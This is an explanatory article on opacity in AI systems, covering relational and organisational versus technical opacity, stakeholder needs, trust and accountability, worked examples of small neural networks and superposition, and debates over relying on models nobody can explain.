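# Opacity in AI Systems: Technical Complexity, Organisational Secrecy, Trust and Accountability

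## What it means for an AI system to be opaque, and to whom

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is opaque to a person who can see its inputs and outputs but cannot find out, or cannot follow, why a given input led to a given output. Credit-scoring software, programs that look for disease in X-rays and the language models behind chatbots are all commonly called black boxes for this reason. Beisbart (2026) reports in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that even computer scientists often find it hard to say why a system answered a particular input as it did.

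Opacity in AI systems comes partly from the systems themselves, which can be too complex for anyone to follow, and partly from the companies and public bodies that run them, which may withhold information or never record it. People disagree about which source matters more, whether an opaque system can deserve trust, and who should answer for its mistakes.

### One refused loan

A woman applies to a bank for a loan. A clerk enters her details, a computer model estimates the risk that she will not repay, and the bank turns her down. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) discusses a case of this kind, taken from *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018). Four of the people involved each lack different information.

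The applicant does not know which facts about her counted, so she cannot tell whether to dispute the refusal or to pay off a debt and try again. The clerk needs to know much less, but must know how to enter the data correctly. If the program accepts dates of birth only as year, month, day and the clerk types the day first, the score is meaningless. The developer who built the model can open every file in it and may still not know which of its internal quantities carry the applicant's details through to the score, which makes the model hard to correct. The regulator wants to find out whether the system has learned to treat a foreign place of birth as a sign of risk.

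They would gain little from exchanging their knowledge. The date format is useless to the regulator, and the developer's files would hardly help the applicant.

### Opacity as a relation

Opacity is a relation between a system and a person who cannot find out or follow what matters about how the system reaches its outputs. Asking whether a system is opaque therefore requires specifying to whom. The literature does not use the term consistently. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that some authors treat opacity as a property of AI systems and others as the situation of the people dealing with them.

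The relational idea owes most to the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave two definitions, in which "epistemic" means having to do with knowledge:

- A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t if and only if X does not, at t, know every epistemically relevant element of it.
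- A process is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know every such element.

The weaker definition mentions a time because people can learn what they don't yet know. For example, a clerk who doesn't understand a system today may understand it after reading the manual. The stronger definition doesn't mention a time. Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science meet it, because the calculations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. He dated the start of such calculations to the mid-1940s, when scientists first ran Monte Carlo methods (calculation by repeated random sampling) on electronic computers.

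Read strictly, the word "every" in the definitions makes a process opaque if even one relevant element is unknown to the person. This is a very low bar, and Humphreys remarked that anyone who wished could define partial and full opacity as well. What counts as "relevant" can also differ between people. Humphreys gave the example of a mathematical proof in which one reader regards a certain step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to need stating. For Zednik, an element might be a step between input and output, and it is relevant if the person can cite it to explain the result. The developer may cite a number inside the model, while the applicant is more likely to cite her income.

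Zednik uses "impossible" in a practical sense: what is impossible depends on a person's time, money and computing power, so better tools can reduce it. Greif points out that a process opaque to every human might not be opaque to another kind of agent, such as a machine.

An older example shows that the same process can be opaque to some people and not to others. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes how teams of human "computers" produced giant mathematical tables for the new decimal system during the French Revolution. Each needed to understand only her own step, so the rest could be opaque to her, but the mathematician in charge could, at least in principle, survey the whole process.

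Later writers have adjusted Humphreys's wording. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, favours a version by Durán and Formanek, in which the person cannot access and survey the steps of the *justification*. He favours it because someone who asks why the bank refused her wants grounds for the refusal, and a causal history of the computation would not supply them. Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, argues that Humphreys's notion fits some machine learning but explains only part of what researchers complain about. They also complain that they lack informative descriptions of a model at a higher level than its individual numbers. That is a good reason to define opacity by whether a person can follow how a system works as well as find out about it, since she can have every element in front of her and still not understand the whole.

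### Models, parameters and training

In machine learning, a *model* is a mathematical function that turns inputs into an output. For the loan, the inputs are facts about the applicant and the output is a number that represents risk. The function contains adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or *weights*, which determine the output for each input. *Training* sets these parameters using examples.

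Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model has a single parameter, w, which starts at 0.5, and that it estimates risk as w times the applicant's debts divided by her income. One past borrower in the training data had debts equal to 0.8 of her income and did not repay, an outcome that counts as 1. The model's estimate for her is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is too low by 0.6. The training program calculates how the square of that error would change if w changed (here the slope is −0.96) and moves w a small step in the direction that reduces it. With a step size of 0.1, w rises to 0.596 and the estimate to about 0.48. The program then moves to the next borrower, and it usually goes through the whole set many times. Training ends with a value of w that fits past loans fairly well but that no person chose.

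A programmer at the bank writing a program by hand might include a rule that refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their income. The rule may be harsh or wrong, but it sits on a particular line of the code, and the programmer can say what it was for. Developers of a learned model, as Zednik describes it, instead choose the general design, the learning procedure and the examples, but normally not the final values of the parameters. He counts this as a strength as well as a drawback, since it allows machine learning to find subtle solutions that people would be unlikely to think of.

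Anyone can see how a model with one parameter works, for example that it predicts more risk when debt is higher, and a patient reader can still understand a model with a dozen. Neural networks are built from layers of simple units, each of which combines its inputs into one number and passes it on, and large networks have billions of parameters. There are too many for anyone to follow directly how training adjusts them, according to *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, and inspecting the finished model does not easily reveal which patterns it uses.

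A model is only one part of an AI system. Tomsett and colleagues also count the training data, the interface and the documentation, and note that several companies in different places may own the parts. Much of what an applicant or a regulator wants to know is found outside the model, in these other parts.

### Secrecy, lack of skill, and scale

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine "thinks"* divides opacity in machine learning into three forms by cause, and most later discussions start from this division.

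- **Secrecy.** A company or public body keeps the workings of its system to itself, perhaps to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the result.
- **Lack of technical skill.** Reading code and statistical models is a specialist's trade, and most of the people whom such systems affect have not learned it.
- **The scale and character of machine learning.** Training tunes a model to do well on a numerical target, using more data and more variables than anyone can hold in mind, and it does not by itself favour solutions that human reasoning can follow.

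*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticises Burrell for not defining opacity itself, though the form of opacity that Burrell attributes to scale is close to Humphreys's notion.

The items in this list can be divided into organisational and technical opacity, the distinction that matters most for what can be done about them. *Organisational opacity* exists because an organisation withholds, fails to record or scatters information it could provide. *Technical opacity* persists even for experts with full access, because the system is complex. If the bank gave an outside expert access to the model, the training data, the record of the decision and the staff who handled it, some of what was obscure would become clear at once, and that part of the opacity was organisational. If the expert still could not say why this applicant received this score, the remaining opacity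 would be technical.

Opacity is still organisational when it results from a failure to keep records. If the bank never recorded which version of its model scored the applicant, searching its archive a year later will not reveal the version, but the bank could have recorded it at the time.

Opacity caused by a lack of skill falls between technical opacity and organisational secrecy. An applicant who cannot read a statistical model would not understand it even with full access, so disclosure alone does not remove this opacity, just as it would not remove technical opacity. But if the model is simple enough for an expert to follow, the bank could pay an expert to explain it to her in ordinary language. Whether the opacity persists then depends on what the organisation is willing to do.

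Müller makes a similar distinction using different names. Opacity is "shallow" when an institution tells people only that the system has decided, although it could find out the reasons. It is "standard" when the system is opaque to experts too. He adds a "deep" kind, which even the best efforts of experts could not remove.

One system can be opaque in all of these ways at once. The bank may refuse to publish its model, the applicant might be unable to read it if the bank did, and the developer might still be unable to explain the applicant's score. The causes can also reinforce each other. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys Opacity, Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) predicts that language models will displace steps in administrative work that people could once survey, and that organisations will then redesign whole processes around the models.

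### What each stakeholder needs to know

A *stakeholder* is anyone with an interest in the system: its developer, the organisation that deploys it, the operator, the decision subject, an auditor or regulator, or the public. The *decision subject* is the person the system makes a decision about, such as a loan applicant or a patient. Tomsett and colleagues describe six roles, including the people whose data was used to train the system, and stress that one person can hold several. For example, someone following a route planner on a phone operates the system, decides which route to take and is affected by that decision.

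| Stakeholder | In the loan case | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Engineers at the bank or a supplier | Which internal quantities drive the score, and what changing them would do |
| Operator | The clerk | What to enter, in what form, and which output to pass on |
| Deployer | The bank, through the staff who decide on loans | What a score means, for example that 0.794 signals high risk |
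| Decision subject | The applicant | Which facts about her counted, and what would have changed the result |
| People in the training data | Past borrowers | What data about them the system uses, and what deleting it would alter |
| Auditor or regulator | Financial authorities, an ombudsman | Whether the score depends on grounds the law forbids |
| The public | Anyone who may one day need a loan | Whether somebody checks such systems and can act on what they find |

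Zednik sorts these needs by the kind of question behind them. The clerk asks *what* the system does, meaning which output it gives for which input. The developer also has to ask *how* it does it. The loan officer, the applicant and the regulator mostly ask *why*, and their answer lies in facts about the world outside the computer, such as incomes, birthplaces and who repays. They may not need to look inside the model at all. A method that lets researchers read a network's inner workings could therefore be a real advance without explaining anything to the applicant, unless somebody turns its findings into the kind of facts she asked for.

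Stakeholders' interests also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues note that an applicant may want to know how to get a lower risk score, while the lender may fear that applicants who understand the system will game it. A past borrower who has her data deleted may find that the model hasn't changed, because a neural network's weights stay the same until someone retrains it.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

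The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. Either can exist without the other, as when people trust a swindler or distrust an honest lender. A system or organisation is trustworthy if it has the qualities that make relying on it reasonable, whether or not anyone does. A survey that finds the public confident in a bank's software therefore measures trust but does not show that the software is any good.

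*Reliance* requires less than trust. The philosopher Richard Holton holds that to rely on something happening is to plan on the supposition that it will, which one can do while having doubts. Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what. They usually illustrate the difference with Annette Baier's test, which is whether a failure would be a betrayal or only a disappointment. Someone who relies on an alarm clock may be annoyed if it fails to ring, but the clock has not betrayed her. Trust also involves leaving the other party some freedom, so beyond a certain point, monitoring people more closely means trusting them less.

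The bank clerk relies on the software much as one relies on a clock. The applicant may trust the bank to treat her fairly, and if she learned that it had marked her down for her birthplace, she could reasonably feel betrayed. Whether anyone can trust the software itself in this fuller sense is contested. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, holds that AI applications are not agents and so are not appropriate candidates for such trust. When people talk about "trust in AI", they often mean only that they are willing to rely on it.

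### Accountability

The standard definition of *accountability* comes from the study of government. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever is entitled to an account, such as a court, parliament, auditor or superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For an AI system, this means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, can be judged on it and may face consequences for it.

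The consequences need not be fines or court orders. Bovens deliberately chose a loose phrase to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress for people. The possibility of a penalty distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information, even if the forum does not impose one in every case.

Transparency alone is not enough for accountability. If the bank published its entire model, outsiders could learn a great deal, but they would not gain the standing to question the bank or the power to make it put things right. Accountability still requires transparency, because a forum needs information to judge by. An organisation can only explain what it knows or can find out, so if even the bank's own experts do not understand the model, the bank will struggle to meet the first part of Bovens's definition, whatever legal right to an explanation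 the applicant may have.

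## Why a trained neural network is hard to understand

A network small enough to work out by hand gives a first idea of where technical opacity comes from. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is either 0 or 1. They feed two neurons, h1 and h2, which feed one output, y:

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = h1 − 2·h2

The instruction max(0, …) turns any negative value into 0. Engineers call this cut-off a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Only four inputs are possible:

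| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. A staircase light with a switch at each end follows the same rule, since flipping either switch changes the light.

Every number in the network is visible: four weights of 1 leading into the neurons, a constant of −1, and weights of 1 and −2 leading out. Yet none of them stands for "exactly one", and it is hard to say what any of them means alone. The −2 cancels h1 only when both inputs are 1, because the −1 keeps h2 at zero in the other three cases. If the −1 became 0, h2 would always equal h1, and the same −2 would produce the outputs 0, −1, −1 and −2. The network would also behave exactly as before if someone multiplied all the numbers leading into h2 by ten and changed the −2 to −0.2.

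Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of n neurons therefore has n! equivalent orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), or 3,628,800 for ten neurons. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, uses this count to show how hard it can be even to tell whether two networks compute the same function. An engineer who compared their weights line by line might find no match between networks that always give the same outputs.

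According to *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), neural networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, because anyone with the weights can write down the whole function. But people generally cannot translate that function into statements about the thing it models, such as borrowers or tumours, and so cannot see how each part contributes to the result.

### From two neurons to trillions of parameters

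A reader can find the small network's rule by trying every combination of inputs. But a network with 30 inputs of 0 or 1 has more than a billion combinations, and real inputs such as incomes and photographs can take many more than two values.

Parameter counts have also grown far beyond what a person could read. The model card for *Kimi K3*, a language model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers. Reading them at one per second without stopping would take almost 89,000 years. For each token, which is a word or a piece of one, the model selects 16 of 896 blocks called experts and uses only about 104 billion parameters. Reading those at the same rate would take about 3,300 years.

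*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a similar release by the French company Mistral in October. Companies that keep their weights closed often don't publish the number of parameters either, which adds organisational opacity to the technical kind. *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams, therefore compares score with size for only nine models, all with open weights. The larger models generally scored higher (correlation 0.82), so the size that makes a model hard to follow tends to come with better answers. However, one DeepSeek model outscored three models of about a trillion parameters despite having roughly half as many.

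### Which property causes the opacity

The usual explanation for the opacity of neural networks, that they are complex, doesn't specify which property makes them opaque. Søgaard wants a more precise answer because a remedy aimed at the wrong property will achieve nothing. He begins by distinguishing two things that experts may be unable to do.

- A network is *inference-opaque* when experts cannot, on inspection, say why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input. ("Inference" is the field's word for running a finished model.)
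- A network is *training-opaque* when experts cannot, on inspection, say how in general the training data produced its parameters.

He compares these to two ways a doctor can justify a cancer diagnosis. She may point to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or say that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer.

Søgaard then considers five properties that other writers have blamed for this opacity. Neural networks are large, they compute with continuous values, and they are nonlinear, which means that the effect of one input can depend on the others. Their parameters have no set meaning, which he calls instrumentality. They also learn step by step from small batches of data, which he calls incrementality.

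To test a property, he adds it to a model that everyone considers transparent and sees whether the model becomes opaque. He prefers this to removing properties from a neural network, because opacity may have several sources. If a book is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences, shortening the sentences won't make it easy, even though they were part of the problem.

His transparent models are small *decision trees*, which are short series of if-else questions, and small *Naive Bayes* classifiers. A Naive Bayes classifier stores how often each feature occurs in each class, such as how often a word occurs in positive film reviews, and combines these frequencies as if the features were independent.

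| Property | Case that Søgaard considers | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A decision tree with thousands or millions of nested questions | Yes | No |
| Continuous values | A tree that splits people by height and age | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | A tree that sorts objects by colour and shape | No | No |
| Parameters without set meaning | A tree with a compound variable, such as mass | No | No |
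| Step-by-step training | A network with only two parameters, trained on data in random order | No | Yes |

The tree for colour and shape puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class, and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other. The hand-computed network sorts all four objects the same way if x1 is 1 for red and x2 is 1 for a box. This rule is nonlinear, since changing x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output when x2 is 0 and lowers it when x2 is 1, yet anyone can follow the tree. Søgaard adds that the ReLU is no stranger than a simple tax system in which people pay nothing extra until their income passes a threshold.

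Many writers argue that neurons in the middle of a network make it hard to understand because they correspond to nothing in particular. Søgaard replies that scientists constantly use variables that combine others. Mass, for example, is volume times density, and a decision tree with a question about mass is no harder to understand than one without it. A neuron that combines hundreds of inputs in a complicated way is hard to understand, but he attributes this to the number of inputs.

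Size is a different obstacle to understanding. A positive film review of 50 words might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a crude explanation of a classifier's output is that the four outweighed the two. In a review of 100 words, it may be eight against four. As reviews get longer, the words that count soon become too many to hold in mind, even with a Naive Bayes model, whose parameters a person can read separately. A decision tree with millions of nested questions would also be too large for a person to understand.

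Although these large models are too big for anyone to take in as a whole, their training is still transparent, because an expert can explain where any one parameter came from. If 300 out of 1,000 positive reviews contain the word "superb", the parameter for that word is 0.3, regardless of how many other parameters the model has or the order of the reviews.

Step-by-step training, by contrast, cannot affect inference-opacity, Søgaard argues, because a network starts with random weights, which could by an extraordinary fluke be exactly those that another network reached after long training. The two networks would be identical, and so equally easy or hard to read, even though one had never seen any data.

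An obvious objection is that Søgaard examines each property alone, whereas real networks combine them. He answers that other learning methods also combine size, instrumentality and incrementality, and that people consider some of these methods transparent when the models are small. He has found no small model in the literature that is inference-opaque, and offers the bold hypothesis that none exist. He acknowledges that he cannot prove that size is the only source of this opacity.

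His result is convincing evidence that size alone is enough to make a model opaque, but not that a huge tree and a huge network are equally opaque. Søgaard discusses a proposal by the philosopher John Zerilli, who calls a model *fathomable* if a person can contemplate all of it at once and *intelligible* if a person can at least inspect it piece by piece. Zerilli thinks that a large linear model is still intelligible and that a neural network is neither fathomable nor intelligible. Søgaard objects that a nonlinear model can be trivially easy to understand, for example one that outputs "confident" whenever a probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2. He adds that people can generally translate a neural network into a decision tree, so it is unclear why only one of them should count as inspectable.

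The example shows that linearity can't be the dividing line, but Zerilli's distinction still holds. In a Naive Bayes model with a million parameters, each parameter still has a meaning that someone can look up. In the hand-computed network, the −2 had no meaning apart from the numbers around it, even though there were only a handful of them. A large model of either kind is too big for people to take in as a whole, but a network is also hard to understand a little at a time because its parts have no meaning on their own.

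### Why the training data do not explain the parameters

The one-parameter credit model described earlier, in which a borrower's default raised w from 0.5 to 0.596, shows how step-by-step training obscures the origin of a weight. Suppose a second borrower had debts of 0.5 times his income and repaid, an outcome of 0. The final value of w depends on which borrower the training program takes first. If it takes the defaulter first, w rises to 0.596 and then falls to about 0.566. If it takes the defaulter second, w falls to 0.475 and then rises to about 0.574.

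The same data give different results because the size of each step depends on the value of w at the time. The defaulter's contribution was not a fixed amount either, since she raised w by 0.096 in one order and by 0.099 in the other.

In a model this simple, the difference would disappear after enough passes through the data with ever smaller steps, and w would end at about 0.90 in either order. Søgaard exempts training methods that guarantee this kind of convergence, but neural network training normally has no such guarantee. It can end at many different sets of weights, depending on the starting weights and the order of the data. He reports that different examples will influence two networks trained on the same data in the same order from different starting weights.

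Training can be opaque in Søgaard's sense even to someone who knows the procedure, which students in a first course on machine learning often have to program themselves. An engineer can know exactly how the program updates weights and have no idea which loans gave a particular weight its value. Søgaard's view therefore need not conflict with *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), which holds that training is transparent and only the trained model is opaque.

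Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, study the broader problem of why experts do not understand how weights develop during training. They compare training to complex natural systems, such as weather and animal populations, and identify three sources of difficulty.

*Sensitivity to the starting point.* In a simple formula that biologists use for population growth, starting values of 0.51 and 0.52 lead to 0.53 and almost 1.00 after ten steps. Neural networks can be similarly sensitive to their starting weights. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, a network learned its task when researchers drew its starting weights from one random distribution, but failed when they changed a single setting of that distribution. In another, the choice of starting weights made a difference of up to 12% in the error rate. For comparison, the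 best error rate in the main image-recognition contest fell by 13.7 percentage points in the five years from 2012.

During training, the change in each weight depends on the current values of all the others and affects how they change next. Because of this feedback, researchers can rarely describe a realistic network with equations they can solve on paper. They have to run experiments and generalise from the results, with the usual risks of statistical inference.

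*Sensitivity to the training data.* Koh and Liang, whose experiment Stein and Raidl describe, altered one training image so slightly that people could not see the change. The network trained on the altered image gave a different answer for 16 of 30 test images, which no one could have predicted by looking at the data.

Søgaard disagrees with Stein and Raidl about what a complete record of training would achieve. He argues that a network's history is inaccessible only if nobody kept it. In his view, a developer who stores every batch and every update has the necessary information, but would have to summarise at least m × n² interactions for a network with n parameters and m batches, or 10¹⁸ for a million of each. Stein and Raidl observe that even researchers who have everything, including the code, the data and the settings, cannot foresee how training will go.

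With a full record of the training, a developer can rerun it without one borrower's data and measure the difference. She can then see how that loan affected that network, but she can't predict how it would affect another. If a company didn't keep a record of the order of its training data, its network's origins are harder to trace than they needed to be, and this part of the opacity is organisational.

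### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Researchers who study the inside of a trained network usually hope to find neurons that each correspond to one recognisable concept, or *feature*, such as irregular income in a credit model. Some neurons do correspond to a single feature, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by a team at the AI company Anthropic, reports that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they appear to respond to several unrelated things.

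*Superposition* is a hypothesis that would explain the polysemanticity observed in neural networks. According to the hypothesis, networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap. Each concept is then a pattern of activity across many neurons, which can be pictured as a direction in a space with one dimension per neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that when concepts outnumber neurons, there cannot be a separate neuron for each concept.

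The smallest interesting case has two neurons and three concepts, A, B and C. Two neurons span a flat plane, and the three concepts can point away from each other in it at angles of 120 degrees:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each pair gives the values of the first and second neurons when only that concept is active. The next layer calculates how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each neuron's current value by the matching number in the concept's pair, adding the two products and setting any negative result to 0.

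Suppose only A is active, so the two neurons have the values (1, 0). The reading for A is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The readings for B and C are both −0.5, which the cut-off sets to 0. The next layer recovers A exactly, although three concepts share two neurons.

Now suppose A and B are active together. Their patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87). The reading for A is 0.5, the reading for B is −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5, and the reading for C is −1, which becomes 0. The network still detects the right two concepts, but each at half its strength. If all three are active, the patterns cancel out and every reading is 0.

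An observer who studied the neurons one at a time would be confused. The first neuron's activation rises with A and falls with both B and C. The second does not respond to A, but its activation rises with B and falls with C. Neither neuron represents a single concept, yet the network represents three distinct ones. The observer would need to know the direction that corresponds to each concept, and training a network does not produce a record of these directions.

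Such overlap is useful only if concepts are *sparse*, that is, rarely active. If A, B and C are each active in one input out of a hundred, independently of each other, two or more are active together in about three inputs out of ten thousand. If each is active half the time, two or more are active together in half of all inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare concepts are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

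The Anthropic team tested the idea by training very small networks on artificial data. In one experiment, they gave a network five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When the features were sparse enough, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

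Large networks represent concepts in spaces with many more dimensions than a plane. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of research on networks' inner workings, explains that such a space contains a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other and so hardly interfere. Kimi K3 has a hidden dimension of 7,168, so it represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers. Two directions picked at random in this space are nearly always within two degrees of a right angle and overlap by about 1%, compared with 50% for A and B. A hundred concepts active at once would typically disturb the reading of another by about 12%.

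Small networks can therefore use superposition, and large ones would benefit from it. It is less certain whether superposition explains most of the polysemantic neurons in large language models. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* reports that some meaningful features have a more complicated shape than a single direction, and in 2026 some researchers argued that the field had misdiagnosed the problem.

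If the hypothesis is roughly right, it fills a gap in Søgaard's account. He compares a neuron to a compound variable such as mass, which is easy to grasp because volume and density belong together, but a polysemantic neuron combines unrelated things. The hypothesis also suggests a remedy. The same review describes a polysemantic network as a compressed version of a larger one in which every neuron would represent one concept, so that researchers who found the right directions could in effect recover the larger network.

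### Essential or only practical

Greif sorts writers on AI opacity partly by whether they think it can be overcome. Some treat it as a technical problem that better computational methods can in principle solve. Others think it is essential to AI systems and that no such method will remove it.

Søgaard considers the difficulty practical. Every step a network takes from input to output is explicit and could be printed out, and the only obstacle to understanding is that there are too many steps. He contrasts the network with Mary, an imaginary doctor whose sleep apnoea patients have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, with sleep apnoea, he suspects that his eyebrows influenced her. Nobody can check, because Mary may not know herself and no brain scan would reveal it. By this standard, a neural network is easier to inspect than the person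 it might replace.

Søgaard says experts can deal with excessive length by summarising. They can train a small model to imitate a large one, or cut away parameters that contribute little. Some methods remove 95% of the parameters with little loss of performance, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000, far too many to follow. Shorter summaries are easier to understand but leave out more of what the network does. Søgaard compares this to retelling *The Lord of the Rings* in one page and then in half a page.

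No human writes the algorithm that a network develops during training, so nobody knows it in advance, but someone may still be able to discover it. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* makes one of several arguments that the opacity is essential. It holds that it is impossible to know which algorithm a network carries out, because the algorithm has no human author. But training could have produced the hand-computed network, and its rule would be just as easy to find by trying the four inputs.

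Stein and Raidl argue more convincingly that the three sources of difficulty they identify are part of how networks learn, so removing them would mean replacing the learning method. They conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, and that reducing it except by building interpretable models from the start "might be a pipe dream".

Their argument is strong for training but applies poorly to inference, because the lucky network example shows that a finished network's readability does not depend on how it was produced. They also mention a way forward. Ecologists cannot calculate the fate of every predator and prey animal, but they can describe how the two populations rise and fall. Researchers might likewise find a coarser level at which networks are easier to describe.

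Müller uses "deep" opacity to describe another kind of limit, which concerns what a system might later do with people's data. Analysts cannot know in advance every pattern that a system may find in a large dataset, so they cannot guarantee that the people in it will stay anonymous, even if they understand the present network perfectly.

Some tasks may also have no short solution. The rule for the staircase light takes only a few words, so any network that follows it has at least one short and complete explanation, however many parameters it contains. Recognising a face or judging a borrower may depend on thousands of small regularities that no simpler rule captures. Søgaard makes the same point about film reviews. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further and argues that attempts to explain AI behaviour by taking networks apart have failed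 for years because of a flawed basic assumption.

If such tasks exist, then for some networks no account can be both complete and short enough for a person to follow. Better tools would not help, because there would be no such account to find. But not everyone needs a complete account. A one-line summary of why the bank refused its applicant leaves out nearly everything about the model, but it is useful to her as long as it is true.

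## Three views on trusting a system that nobody can explain

When nobody can follow a model, it is hard to tell whether a short summary of its reasons is true. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about what this means for decisions with serious consequences, such as a cancer diagnosis, a prison sentence or a refused loan. Supporters of the understanding view argue that people should not rely on a system for such decisions unless somebody understands how it works. Supporters of the reliability view think people can rely on a system if it is right often enough, whether or not anyone understands it. Supporters of the disclosure view, largely legal scholars, think the debate overlooks how much organisations could disclose about even the most complicated model.

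### The understanding view

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes a case for the understanding view that many later writers have tried to answer. In outline, her argument is:

1. People should rely on a system for a high-stakes decision only if they can foresee, contest and correct its errors.
2. They can do so only if somebody can follow how the system reaches its outputs.
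3. Nobody can follow how an opaque system does this, and a separate explanation produced afterwards does not change that.
4. People should therefore not rely on opaque systems for high-stakes decisions.

Rudin wants developers to build *inherently interpretable models*, which are simple enough for a person to follow directly. One of her examples is a model that uses three rules to predict whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Suppose a clerk records four prior offences for a 30-year-old man who has three. The defendant can see that the mistake changed the prediction, and his lawyer needs only the court record to correct it. He can also dispute the rules, for example the one that applies only to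 men.

Many US courts instead use COMPAS, a program whose owner keeps the calculation secret. It draws on more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file, and those defendants cannot tell whether it affected their score. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this. A judge who does know still has to guess how far an especially brutal crime should raise the score.

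Developers often add a *post-hoc explanation* to an opaque model, usually by building a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because a completely faithful one could replace the original model. If the explanation agrees with the original in 90 cases out of 100, it is wrong about the other ten, and the people affected have no way to tell which ten.

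A model built to imitate another can closely match its predictions and still misrepresent the reasons for them. Rudin describes a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in her data, so a second model that used race could reproduce most of the predictions. Anyone who used the second model to explain a black defendant's prediction would tell him it was based on his race, although the first model never used race. Rudin prefers to call such accounts summaries of a model's predictions. She adds that engineers then have to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

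Critics reply that she asks too much of an explanation. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, accepts that many explanations of neural networks are incomplete and even unrealistic, but thinks it is broadly right to put ease of understanding first. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximations can improve people's working knowledge of a black box and help doctors justify decisions they base on it. Every useful explanation leaves something out. A map of an underground railway, for example, distorts the distances between stations, but passengers can still use it to reach the right one.

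Passengers know, however, that the map is reliable about the order of the stations but not about distances, whereas a defendant who receives an approximate explanation does not know whether it is accurate in his case. Rudin's argument therefore shows that an approximation is a poor basis for contesting an individual decision, unless somebody can establish that it holds for that individual. Approximations can still be useful, since a doctor may learn from one roughly what a program responds to.

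### Deep opacity and consent

Müller also demands understanding, but his reason is that people need to justify their decisions, and what they can justify depends on what they are able to know. In criminal law, for example, the athlete Oscar Pistorius's sentence for shooting his girlfriend through a closed door depended on what he believed, and should have known, about who was behind it. Müller wants the people who use an AI system to be able to explain the decisions they base on it, but he does not expect the system to explain its own reasoning.

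Müller sees "deep" opacity, the impossibility of knowing everything a dataset may one day reveal, as also a problem for consent. If the bank asks the loan applicant for permission to keep her spending records for research, it cannot tell her what they might reveal if someone later combined them with another dataset. Müller concludes that her consent cannot be properly informed, and a more readable credit model would not change that.

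Taken strictly, this argument would rule out nearly all consent. A patient who agrees to an operation does not know everything that may follow, and people could always draw unexpected conclusions from paper records. Müller's own standard is milder. He requires people to know at least the main implications of what they agree to, and he accepts that the demand for justification varies with the stakes.

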